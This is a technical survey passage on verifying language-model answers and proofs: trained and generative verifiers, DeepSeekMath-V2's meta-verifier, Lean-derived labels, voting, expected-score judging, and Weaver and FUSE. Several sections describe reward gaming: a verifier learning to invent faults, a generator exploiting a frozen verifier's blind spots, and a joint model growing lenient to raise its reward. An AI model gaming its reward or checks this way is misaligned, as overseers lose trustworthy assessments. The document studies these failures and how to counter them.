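In one GSM8K problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. One solution overlooked the word "each" and gave a price of $8 for the pair. A conventional reward model scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the correct price of $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015. For a wrong MATH solution, the conventional model's score was 0.827. The generative verifier's average over 32 checks was 0.438, so it must have missed the mistake in some of them.

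Training a verifier requires examples of solutions being checked. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write these checks and kept the ones that reached the right verdict. However, a model that guesses gets the verdict right half the time, so many of the checks they kept were poor. They got better checks by showing the model a correct reference solution while it wrote them. The verifier itself never sees a reference solution. It is also trained to write correct solutions, which can improve its checks.

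A nine-billion-parameter verifier trained on GSM8K raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro. It also transferred to harder mathematics, raising the share from 28% to 44.6% on MATH and from 37.9% to 53.5% on abstract algebra questions. With the same candidates, it did better than conventional reward models and an untrained judge. These models are now old, but most later designs also have the verifier write out its check of an answer.

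### One model that solves and verifies

A separate verifier needs its own training data and memory. Yet reinforcement learning on problems with known answers already produces large numbers of solutions labelled correct or wrong. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, use them to train the same model as a verifier. Their method, RL^V, maximises

(reward for solving) + λ × (log-probability of the right "Yes" or "No" verdict)

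with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions in the second term. The verifier gives its verdict at once, without a written check. At inference, the model usually writes many solutions, scores them, and adds up the scores for each final answer.

Most of the experiments used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on MATH. The paper's summary reports a gain of over 20% on MATH, but the gain on MATH500 with 512 samples was 4%. The baseline was a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning that judged its own answers without being trained to do so. RL^V matched its accuracy with as few as 1/32 of the samples.

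Without further training, RL^V also did better on MATH², whose problems each combine two skills from MATH. On physics questions from GPQA, its advantage with 512 samples was more than 10%. Joint training also raised single-attempt accuracy on all three tests, so better verification doesn't account for all of the gains. A cleaner test of verification paired the trained verifier with the original Qwen model, whose single-attempt accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 58.6% after training. Voting weighted by the verifier's scores was 5% more accurate than majority voting, even though the verifier had never trained on that model's solutions.

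The weight λ has to be chosen carefully because, with GRPO, raising it increased verdict accuracy from about 50% to 80% but lowered solving accuracy from about 54% to 35%. With Leave-One-Out PPO, another reinforcement-learning method, solving accuracy peaked near λ = 1, where verdict accuracy was also good.

### Judging answers in pairs

RL^V scores each answer separately, without an explanation. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Explanatory Verifier, which takes two answers to the same question and generates an explanation of its judgement, along with a rating from 0 to 10 for each answer. Differences between the answers can expose errors. The verifier can also rate both answers low to indicate that neither is right, which majority voting can't do when the same mistake appears twice.

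The reward encourages ratings that match an answer's chance of being correct. The software converts a rating v into a probability q = 0.1 + 0.08v. The reward is ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, summed over the two answers. Rating a wrong answer 10 gives a reward of −2.30, while rating it 5 gives −0.69. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, a rating of 7.5 gives the highest expected reward, because it makes q equal to 0.7.

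Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 3,634 pairs of its own answers to 628 mathematics questions, apart from a small validation set, and then added programming problems. The verifier rates two answers, and the system draws more only if both seem wrong. With answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, the system reached 77% on AIME 2025 with 75% of the tokens that majority voting used. So the verifier worked on a stronger generator than the one whose answers it had trained on, though AIME has only 30 problems. Its comments helped less consistently as feedback for writing a new answer, where the largest gain was 6 points and one model lost a point.

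### Scoring proofs and checking the criticisms

Garg and colleagues left proofs out of their training data because they couldn't check them reliably by program. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier specifically for proofs. It works without a reference solution and gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified;
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details;
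- 0 for a proof with fatal errors or serious gaps.

Citing a paper is not enough for a score of 1 unless the solution also proves the cited result.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had a DeepSeek model write and refine proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The verifier summarises the faults it finds in a proof and then gives a score. At first, its reward was 1 − |its score − the mathematician's score|, or zero if its output was in the wrong format.

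That reward does not depend on whether the reported faults are real. Suppose an expert gives the p² − 1 proof 0.5 because of a gap in step 2. A verifier that also gives 0.5 earns the full reward, whether it identifies that gap or wrongly faults step 5 for testing only one prime. Step 5 is sound because one prime with p² − 1 = 24 is enough to rule out any larger divisor. The verifier can therefore learn to invent faults.

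To prevent this, experts rated analyses on whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings, and the researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The analysis that identifies the gap in step 2 keeps its reward, while the one that objects to step 5 should lose most of it.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy. But the meta-verifier supplied both the quality ratings and part of the training reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. New expert ratings would be stronger evidence that the analyses improved.

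### The loop between prover and verifier

The trained verifier next helps to train a generator. The generator writes a proof and marks it by the same rubric, and its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own mark) × (quality of its self-assessment)

With the gap in step 2, the proof score is 0.5. The total reward is 0.62 if the generator's self-assessment is accurate and well argued, but at most 0.50 if it claims full marks. If the generator fills the gap and marks the proof correctly, the reward is 1. The generator therefore has an incentive to find and repair faults before it finishes.

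As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model checks several times whether the fault is real, and a majority decides.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score. If no analysis has a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

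This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. It works because repeated analyses can find faults that a single one misses. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding a fault, 16 analyses have a 97% chance. But if the verifier can't recognise a fault at all, every analysis misses it, and the next verifier learns to accept the proof. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but give no figure.

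For contest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then used the criticisms to rewrite the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 analyses. Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six, plus part of a fifth, from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

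The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 analyses, and on the others the generator usually identified the real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that the verifier can judge contest proofs, though it covers only 24 problems. The same search wasn't run with a weaker verifier, so the contest scores don't show how much the check on criticisms contributed.

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved their verifiers' results on proofs but not their precision on problems with a final answer. They concluded that current models often reward style or correct-looking procedure rather than valid mathematics.

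### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison for a similar design and shows that invented or incomplete reasons are still common. On 888 university-level proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis.

They trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Intern-S2-Preview, in stages and tested each stage on 94 held-out proofs:

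| Stage | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward that also covers the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| All of eight checks must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

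Rewarding the verifier for its reasons raised balanced F1 by 2.6 points. The largest gain, 12.7 points, came from balancing the training data better. The extra expert-labelled proofs were mostly faulty, which made the verifier too strict, so the researchers had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions. This supplied about 1,200 valid examples.

Requiring all eight checks to accept a proof hardly reduced the share of valid proofs accepted. If the checks were independent and each accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, only 19% would pass all eight, so the checks must agree on most valid proofs.

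The final verifier beat GPT-5.5, which had a balanced F1 of 70.6 on the same proofs. With 94 proofs, small differences between stages could be due to chance. The training data may have included other proofs of the same problems, so this does not test transfer to new problems.

### Labels from a proof checker

Expert labels remain expensive. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) reduces the cost by labelling proofs through agreement among several models, with human audits. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman et al., 2026) uses Lean instead. A Claude model writes a proof in which each sentence has a matching step in Lean code, without seeing whether the code works. Lean then checks the code. The sentences before the first failure count as correct and the rest as incorrect. In the p² − 1 proof, step 2 would be labelled incorrect, because Lean would reject a formal step that derives divisibility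 by 8 only from both factors being even.

Lean can also reject a step for purely technical reasons, so a second model reads the error and filters out those cases. The filter misses some of these cases. In an audit of 60 supposed mathematical errors from the two most common classes, Claude Opus 5 judged 26 of the steps sound. The finished set has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps.

The researchers gave Qwen3-4B the same amount of training on different data. The verifiers read only ordinary language, and the benchmarks use different accuracy measures:

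| Training | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
| Solving problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 52.4 |
| PRM800K (human labels) | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| LeanPRM (Lean labels) | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |

The Lean labels gave better results than PRM800K on three of these four benchmarks. The exception was ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the Lean training data, so the other three benchmarks are fairer tests. The researchers didn't try the same proofs with labels from a judge, so some of the gain on the other benchmarks may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean.

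Training on solving raised the model's accuracy on the kind of problem it was trained to solve from 30.0% to 47.5%, but did not make it a better verifier. Zhou and colleagues had found that better solvers were usually better verifiers on problems with short answers. The link seems weaker for proofs. Across 11 models, Kong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.21 between proving ability and balanced F1 as a verifier. Better provers rejected more invalid proofs, but some also rejected many valid ones.

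Better benchmark scores also led to only slightly better selection. Given 16 proofs per problem from IMO-GradingBench, the LeanPRM verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for random choice. About 30% of the proofs were correct, so the LeanPRM verifier's balanced accuracy of 66.4% implies that at least 39% of the proofs it accepts across all problems are correct. It was less accurate when choosing among proofs of the same problem, perhaps because it accepts more proofs on easier problems.

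### Retraining the verifier as the generator improves

A generator trained against a verifier stops making the mistakes the verifier catches, so the mistakes the verifier misses become a larger share of those that remain. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore alternates between updating the critic and updating the generator.

Experiments in two papers support retraining the verifier as the generator learns. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier's error rate rose as the generator learned, and updating both gave the best results on all five benchmarks. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that an evaluator improved more when trained on the current generator's answers, and that continuing to train it on an older generator's answers could make it worse. Both papers propose joint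 training, so the settings may have been chosen because it helps there.

The RL^V and Explanatory Verifier results show that a verifier can work with a generator whose outputs it was not trained on. But in both cases the generator had not trained against the verifier, so it had not learned to produce the errors the verifier misses.

The source of the new labels also matters. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a frozen verifier's scores for generated images agreed less and less with an external panel as the generator changed. When the researchers retrained the verifier on its own labels over five rounds, agreement recovered briefly each time, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

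When one model both solves and verifies, training can raise its reward just by making its verdicts more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) counters this by continuing to train the verifier on labelled examples and penalising it for accepting too much. DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labels also come from the model, but they are more reliable than a single verdict because they use many analyses and a separate check of each fault. They still can't correct an error that every analysis shares, so a developer needs some labels from experts, a proof checker or known answers.

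Before retraining, the developer can rerun the pilot on the new generator's candidates, since a new pass mark may be enough.

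## Getting better verdicts from existing models

A developer can often get better verdicts without training a verifier, by asking an existing one for several verdicts, letting it reason for longer, using more of the information in its scores, or combining it with other verifiers. Each method addresses a different kind of error, and asking for more verdicts can make the results worse.

### Asking for several verdicts

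A judge's verdict can change from one call to the next, so one remedy is to call it several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a judge accepts correct candidates 80% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, with independent calls. A majority of three calls then accepts about 90% of correct candidates and 22% of wrong ones, which reduces both kinds of error.

Calls about the same candidate aren't independent, though, because a persuasive wrong answer can mislead a judge on most calls. Iyengar therefore gives each candidate its own probability q that a call accepts it. A majority vote over many calls almost always accepts the candidate if q is above one half and almost always rejects it if q is below one half, so a wrong answer that passes 70% of single calls will pass nearly every large vote.

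Let t₁ and f₁ be the true and false positive rates of a single call, and tₖ and fₖ those of a majority of k calls. The limit on accept-or-reject selection depends only on the generator's odds and t/f. Extra calls change only t/f, so they lower precision exactly when tₖ/fₖ is less than t₁/f₁. Rearranged, the condition is

fₖ/f₁ > tₖ/t₁

Voting lowers precision when it increases acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of correct ones, so a higher false positive rate does not always mean lower precision.

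Suppose half of all candidates are correct and have q = 0.9. Of the wrong ones, 60% are tempting and have q = 0.7, and the rest have q = 0.1.

| Calls per candidate | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 46.0% | 66.2% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 48.2% | 66.9% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60.0% | 62.5% |

Three calls help slightly and nine do harm, so a good result with three calls does not justify using more.

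Iyengar measured the effect with a pool of eight judges, choosing one at random for each call. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and of correct answers by 1.026. The condition held, as expected when most of the judges accept the same wrong answers, but the loss of precision was small. For a problem that the generator solves half the time, these rates imply a fall from 64.7% to 64.1%. When Iyengar applied the condition to each problem separately, nine calls lowered the precision limit on 61% of problems but barely changed the average limit. Measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the eight extra calls per candidate gave no useful improvement.

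On GPQA, the same change made the verifier accept wrong answers 25% less often and correct answers 7% more often. It raised the limit for 86% of problems, and the average limit from 56.9% to 63.8%. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The gain grew because precision matters more once the system has enough candidates to find one that passes.

A developer can find out which case applies by calling the judge several times on each pilot candidate and comparing the two factors problem by problem.

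### Letting the verifier reason for longer

A reasoning model can also use extra computation for a single, longer check. Pandit and colleagues ran three verifiers at low, medium and high reasoning effort on Hard2Verify, the benchmark of olympiad solutions with a human label for every step. From low to high effort, the balanced F1 on single steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B, so the smaller model at high effort beat the larger one at low effort. GPT-5, which started higher, improved by 12.3% in relative terms.

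They then tried to match the high-effort result by combining several low-effort checks. They sampled 32 checks of each solution from gpt-oss-20B, drew sets of 4 to 16, and took a majority vote on every step. The votes were no better than a single check.

Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is inherently sequential, so several quick readings can't replace one careful one. Majority voting may also be part of the reason, because if a quick check catches a certain mistake 30% of the time, a majority of 15 such checks catches it only 5% of the time. More checks can help under a stricter rule, such as the requirement in *AdvancedMathBench* that all eight checks accept a proof. The comparison on Hard2Verify covers one small model and one voting rule, so it doesn't show that parallel checks are useless in general.

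### Using the probabilities behind a score

Another weakness of judges that give scores is that two candidates often get the same score. When Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of agent runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 26.7% of the comparisons were ties.

The model has more information than the score it prints. Before it writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score token, and a conventional judge keeps only the most likely one. Suppose a judge scores two candidates from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

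| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 5% | 25% | 70% | 5 | 4.65 |
| Candidate B | 15% | 30% | 55% | 5 | 4.40 |

The most likely score is 5 for both, so a conventional judge scores them equally. The expected score is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability, and it is higher for A.

LLM-as-a-Verifier, the method that Kwok and colleagues published in July 2026, uses this expected score and averages it over several criteria and several evaluations:

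R = (1/CK) Σ Σ Σ P(score g | task, criterion c, candidate) × value of g

The sums run over C criteria, K repeated evaluations and G possible scores. The verifier reads two candidates side by side, analyses them, and scores each on a 20-point scale. The scale uses letters instead of numbers, so that each score is a single token with its own probability.

For coding agents there are three criteria: whether the run meets every requirement of the task, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. Kwok and colleagues wrote these by hand. They measured the effect of each part of the method on 200 sampled runs, using the share of pairs in which the successful run scored higher than the failed one:

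| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of 20 score tokens instead of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 evaluations instead of 1 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Three criteria instead of one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The finer scale seems to help mainly by breaking ties. Going from 1 token to 20 raised the ratio of the average score gap to its standard deviation from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps followed a bell curve, that would add less than one point of accuracy, but the observed gain was 4.4 points. Repeating the evaluation also breaks ties for a conventional judge. With 16 evaluations, its tie rate fell to 5.5% and its accuracy rose to about that of a single evaluation with expected scores.

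One pair of runs shows both the benefit and the risk. The task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with that of the new query. The other agent gave up waiting, added indexes to a copy of the database, and ran the original query there for comparison. Indexes can change the order of tied rows, so this comparison was unsound, and the agent's new query failed the hidden test. Gemini noticed the flaw but described it mildly.

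In 100 evaluations, the conventional 5-point judge scored the correct run higher 12 times and tied 88 times. Expected scores on the same scale ranked the correct run higher 69 times and the wrong run higher 31 times. On the 20-point scale, the split was 77 to 23. With its ties settled by coin toss, the conventional judge would have been right about 56 times. The expected score is therefore better on average, but the conventional judge never scored the wrong run higher, so its ties can be a useful warning where a wrong choice would have serious consequences.

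The gain was larger on robot videos. Kwok and colleagues used Qwen 3.6 35B to decide which of two recordings showed more progress on a task. Accuracy on 500 pairs was 70.8% with conventional scores, 81.5% with one evaluation using expected scores, and 87.4% with the average of eight such evaluations.

The method needs token probabilities, which some companies' interfaces don't provide. As a workaround, GPT-5.5 wrote an analysis of each pair, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read it before scoring. With one evaluation, this was right for 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores and 74.7% for Gemini without the analysis. So both the stronger model's reasoning and the finer score contributed to the gain.

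### Choosing a winner from pairwise comparisons

Comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce this with a tournament:

1. Arrange the candidates in a random circle and compare each with its neighbours. Every candidate appears once in the first position of the prompt and once in the second, so a judge's preference for either position cancels out on average.
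2. Take the few candidates with the best results as "pivots".
3. Compare every candidate with every pivot, skipping pairs already compared.
4. Submit the candidate with the best average result over all its comparisons.

With 20 candidates and five pivots, this takes at most 20 + 75 + 10 = 105 comparisons. A comparison counts as a partial win, with the size of each share depending on the score gap. After the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, A's share against B is

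1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

For candidates A and B, with expected scores of 4.65 and 4.40, this gives A 0.516 of a win and B 0.484. Kwok and colleagues call the share a preference probability, but it cannot exceed 0.73, even when one candidate has the top score and the other the bottom. The share is useful for ranking, but it is not the chance that A is better.

The tournament was tested on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 20 runs per task. V1, an earlier method by Singh and colleagues, also compares candidates in pairs.

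| Method | Comparisons in total | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no selection | 0 | 52.6% |
| V1, smallest budget | 1,400 | 64.6% |
| V1, largest budget | 9,800 | 65.5% |
| Tournament, 1 pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Tournament, 5 pivots | 6,609 | 66.3% |
| Tournament, 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

The first 1,400 comparisons added 12 points, and the next 11,700 added less than three. Each task counts for 1.1 points, so most differences between the selection methods amount to one or two tasks. A developer with a limited budget can start with one pivot.

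The headline result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 86.5% with five GPT-5.5 runs per task, amounts to 77 of 89 tasks. A single run solved about 74 on average, and a perfect verifier would have solved 82, so the verifier recovered about three of the eight additional tasks available. Each comparison used 24 calls, eight for each of the three criteria. On medical-records tasks, the method raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%.

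### Estimating each verifier's reliability with few labels

Repeated calls to one model can't remove errors that the model makes consistently. Different models may make different errors, but they also differ in quality. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined up to 33 open reward models and judges, whose success rates at selecting answers differed by up to 37.5 points. Weighting them using a fully labelled data set raised success by up to 11.2 points over a plain average. When only 1% of the data was labelled, accuracy fell by an average of 20.1%.

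Weaver needs few labels because it estimates each verifier's reliability mostly from how often the verifiers agree with each other. It converts every score into a yes-or-no verdict and discards verifiers that seem uninformative. It then assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent once we know whether the candidate is correct. Under that assumption, two verifiers can agree more often than chance only because both respond to whether the candidate is correct.

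For verifier i, let dᵢ = tᵢ − fᵢ, the difference between its true and false positive rates. If a share p of the candidates is correct, then the excess agreement between verifiers i and j is

Cᵢⱼ = P(both accept) − P(i accepts) × P(j accepts) = p(1 − p)dᵢdⱼ

With three verifiers there are three such equations and three unknowns, so

d₁² = C₁₂C₁₃ / (C₂₃ p(1 − p))

Suppose a small labelled sample shows that half the candidates are correct. Three verifiers accept 50%, 55% and 50% of all candidates, and their excess agreements are C₁₂ = 0.10, C₁₃ = 0.08 and C₂₃ = 0.05. Then d₁² = 0.008/0.0125 = 0.64, so d₁ = 0.8. Since the first verifier accepts half of all candidates, its true positive rate must be 90% and its false positive rate 10%. The same calculation gives 80% and 30% for the second, and 70% and 30% for the third. It uses labels only to estimate the share of correct candidates. With more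 verifiers the equations won't all hold exactly, so Weaver finds the rates that fit them best.

Weaver then combines the verdicts with Bayes' rule. It starts with the odds p/(1 − p) and multiplies them by t/f for each verifier that accepts and by (1 − t)/(1 − f) for each that rejects. If only the first of the three verifiers accepts a candidate, the odds are

1 × (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.7) × (0.3/0.7) = 1.10

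which is a 52% chance of being correct. A majority vote would have rejected this candidate.

Weaver's weak point is its assumption that verifiers err independently, since judges share many errors. If two verifiers were near copies of each other, they would agree whether or not they were right. Weaver would then overestimate their reliability and count the same evidence twice.

In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver used labels for about 1% of the questions. Averaged over MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and two sets of general-knowledge questions, the results were:

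| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten reward models that rank high on RewardBench | 69.1% |
| Majority voting | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked reward model on RewardBench | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.7% with one answer. The ten top-ranked models on the leaderboard, used together, barely beat taking the first answer, which is further evidence that a high benchmark rank doesn't guarantee good selection.

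### Distilling the combination into a small model

Running all the verifiers on 100 answers takes far more compute than generating the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probability from the question and the answer. The model fits on a laptop, according to *Weaver* (2025), a shorter account of the work by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen. On GPQA Diamond, the smaller model kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance. It reduced the compute used for verification by 99.97%, and the compute used for the whole system, including generation, by about 97%.

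A model that small is unlikely to follow graduate-level science, so it has probably learned surface features that go with Weaver's approval on this kind of question. It was trained and tested on an 80:20 split of the data. A developer who copies the approach should keep all the answers to a question on the same side of the split. Otherwise the small model can learn which final answer Weaver prefers for each question, and the test will overstate how well it works on new questions.

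### Combining verifiers without any labels

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels at all. It starts from a 2015 method by Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, which assumes that more than half of the verifiers are better than chance and that the errors of any three are independent once we know whether the candidate is correct.

Weaver uses its labels to estimate p, the share of correct candidates. FUSE gets p from the verdicts of three verifiers at a time. Let T be their three-way covariance, the average product of the three verdicts' deviations from their means, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Under the assumptions, T = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)d₁d₂d₃. Dividing T² by the product of the three pairwise terms removes the unknown reliabilities:

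T² / (C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = (1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p))

For example, a ratio of 2.25 means that p is either 0.2 or 0.8. If the verifiers are better than chance, a positive T means that p is 0.2.

The same quantities can be used to test for dependence without labels. If the verifiers' errors are independent, Tᵢⱼₖ/Cᵢⱼ should equal (1 − 2p)dₖ for verifiers i, j and k, so the ratio should stay the same when we fix k and change the other two. A large variation rules out independence, but a small one doesn't prove it. FUSE chooses a pass mark for each verifier that makes this variation as small as possible.

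After estimating the error rates, FUSE calculates each candidate's chance of being correct from each set of three verifiers and averages the results. It treats these averages as provisional labels, fits a weighted combination of the original scores to them, and submits the candidate with the highest combined score. This avoids the stronger assumption that all the verifiers are jointly independent. Jaffe and colleagues' original way of combining verdicts relies on that assumption, and it did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings.

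Lee and colleagues compared the methods on Weaver's data and two harder datasets. Weaver and logistic regression, a standard way to learn weights, used labels for 5% of the questions.

| Questions | One answer | Majority vote | Plain average | Logistic regression | Weaver | FUSE | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 42.9 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 69.3 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.3 | 49.5 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |
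| MATH-500 | 78.0 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| MMLU | 82.6 | 84.1 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 74.4 | 87.0 | 91.8 | 90.2 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1 | – | 51.4 | 53.4 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 100 |
| IMO Shortlist | 53.3 | 57.7 | 63.8 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 63.8 | – |

The first five rows use answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Across these rows, the mean score is 67.6% for majority voting, 77.9% for the plain average, 81.8% for Weaver and 81.9% for FUSE. So about 10 of the 14 points that Weaver and FUSE gain over majority voting come from using many verifiers, and about 4 from weighting them well. More elaborate methods should therefore be compared with a plain average.

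Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% for Weaver on GPQA Diamond, but Lee and colleagues report 64.1% on Diamond and 66.4% on the full GPQA set. Iyengar got only about 43% on GPQA from Weaver's released scores. Given these lower results, a developer can't count on getting 72.1%.

The two harder sets show when weighting matters. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 50 answers to each of 649 questions, and seven models checked them. Lee and colleagues kept only questions with at least one correct answer, so a perfect verifier would score 100%. FUSE scored 2.2 points higher than a single answer, while the plain average scored 0.7 points lower. GPT-5.2, the best single verifier, reached 53.5%. On these questions, no method of combining the verifiers closed much of the gap between a single answer and a perfect verifier.

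On 123 modified problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad's shortlist, nine verifiers were about equally good and their errors were nearly independent, so weighting them could add little. FUSE only matched the plain average, and Weaver was about two problems behind.

Labels can make results worse if they come from the wrong task. Lee and colleagues combined questions from the first five sets, used answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and took all the labels from GPQA. Weaver scored 58.4%, compared with 64.2% for the plain average and 65.2% for FUSE.

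FUSE looks for the hidden yes-or-no property that best explains the verifiers' agreement, and only the assumption that most of them beat chance connects that property to correctness. If most of the verifiers score a polished wrong answer above a clumsy correct one, FUSE will rank them the same way, and the unlabelled data won't reveal the mistake. A few labelled problems are therefore still worth having as a final check, even though the method doesn't need them. FUSE also has to run every verifier on every candidate, and it needs many candidates per question to estimate the covariances.

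### Several checks on a shared budget

Sometimes an answer has to pass several checks, some of which take far fewer resources than others. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides which candidate to check next and which check to run. It estimates the resources needed to finish certifying each candidate and concentrates on those that need the least, but occasionally checks others in case its early estimates are wrong.

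The algorithm certifies a candidate when, for every check,

average score − √((2/n) ln(4Dn²/δ)) ≥ pass mark

at some point during the run. Here n is the number of times the check has run on that candidate, D is the number of candidates multiplied by the number of checks, and δ is the accepted chance of certifying anything that doesn't qualify. The subtracted term allows for luck in a small number of calls. This guarantee is expensive. With 100 candidates, three checks, a pass mark of 0.5 and δ at 5%, each check has to run about 160 times on a candidate, even if it accepts every time.

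Xue and colleagues tested the algorithm on one Qwen3-8B answer to each of 100 GSM8K questions, replaying stored verdicts to supply the many calls. They used three checks. The first, which needed the least compute, looked for a readable final answer. The second had Qwen3-8B solve the question again and compared the results. The third, which needed the most compute, compared the answer with the majority of five new solutions. With the same compute budget, the algorithm certified more correct answers than methods that spread the calls evenly or ignored how much compute each check needed.

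The guarantee covers the average score on each check, not whether the answer is correct. If Qwen3-8B usually makes the same mistake on a question, the wrong answer passes all three checks, and running them more often only increases the algorithm's confidence in it.

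## Making one verifier serve many kinds of task

A verifier that selects well on one benchmark can be useless on another. When Iyengar submitted the candidate with the highest Weaver score, accuracy was 86–93% on MATH-500 but about 43% on GPQA, which is lower than with a single judge call and about the same as picking a candidate at random.

It is hard to say what went wrong, because GPQA covers different subjects from MATH-500 and its questions are multiple choice and harder for the generator. The released scores may also be part of the problem, since Weaver did much better on GPQA in the *FUSE* experiments. A developer who wants one verifier for many tasks needs tests that change one factor at a time.

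### Four kinds of generalisation

A verifier may be used on new subjects, harder problems, outputs from new generators, or tasks without a single right answer. Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others, so each needs its own test.

| Change | Data to hold out | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| New subject | Every question from one subject | Difficulty and generator |
| Harder problems | Problems the generator rarely solves | Subject and generator |
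| New generator | Every answer from one family of models | The problems |
| No single right answer | Verdicts from experts who did not help to write the criteria | The answers they judge |

Holding data out means not using it for anything before the test, including choosing the prompt or pass mark. A random split is not enough because it can put law questions in both the training and test data, and a good score on those questions is little evidence of how the verifier will do on a subject it has never seen. A developer with data from several subjects can hold out each one in turn and report the worst result as well as the average.

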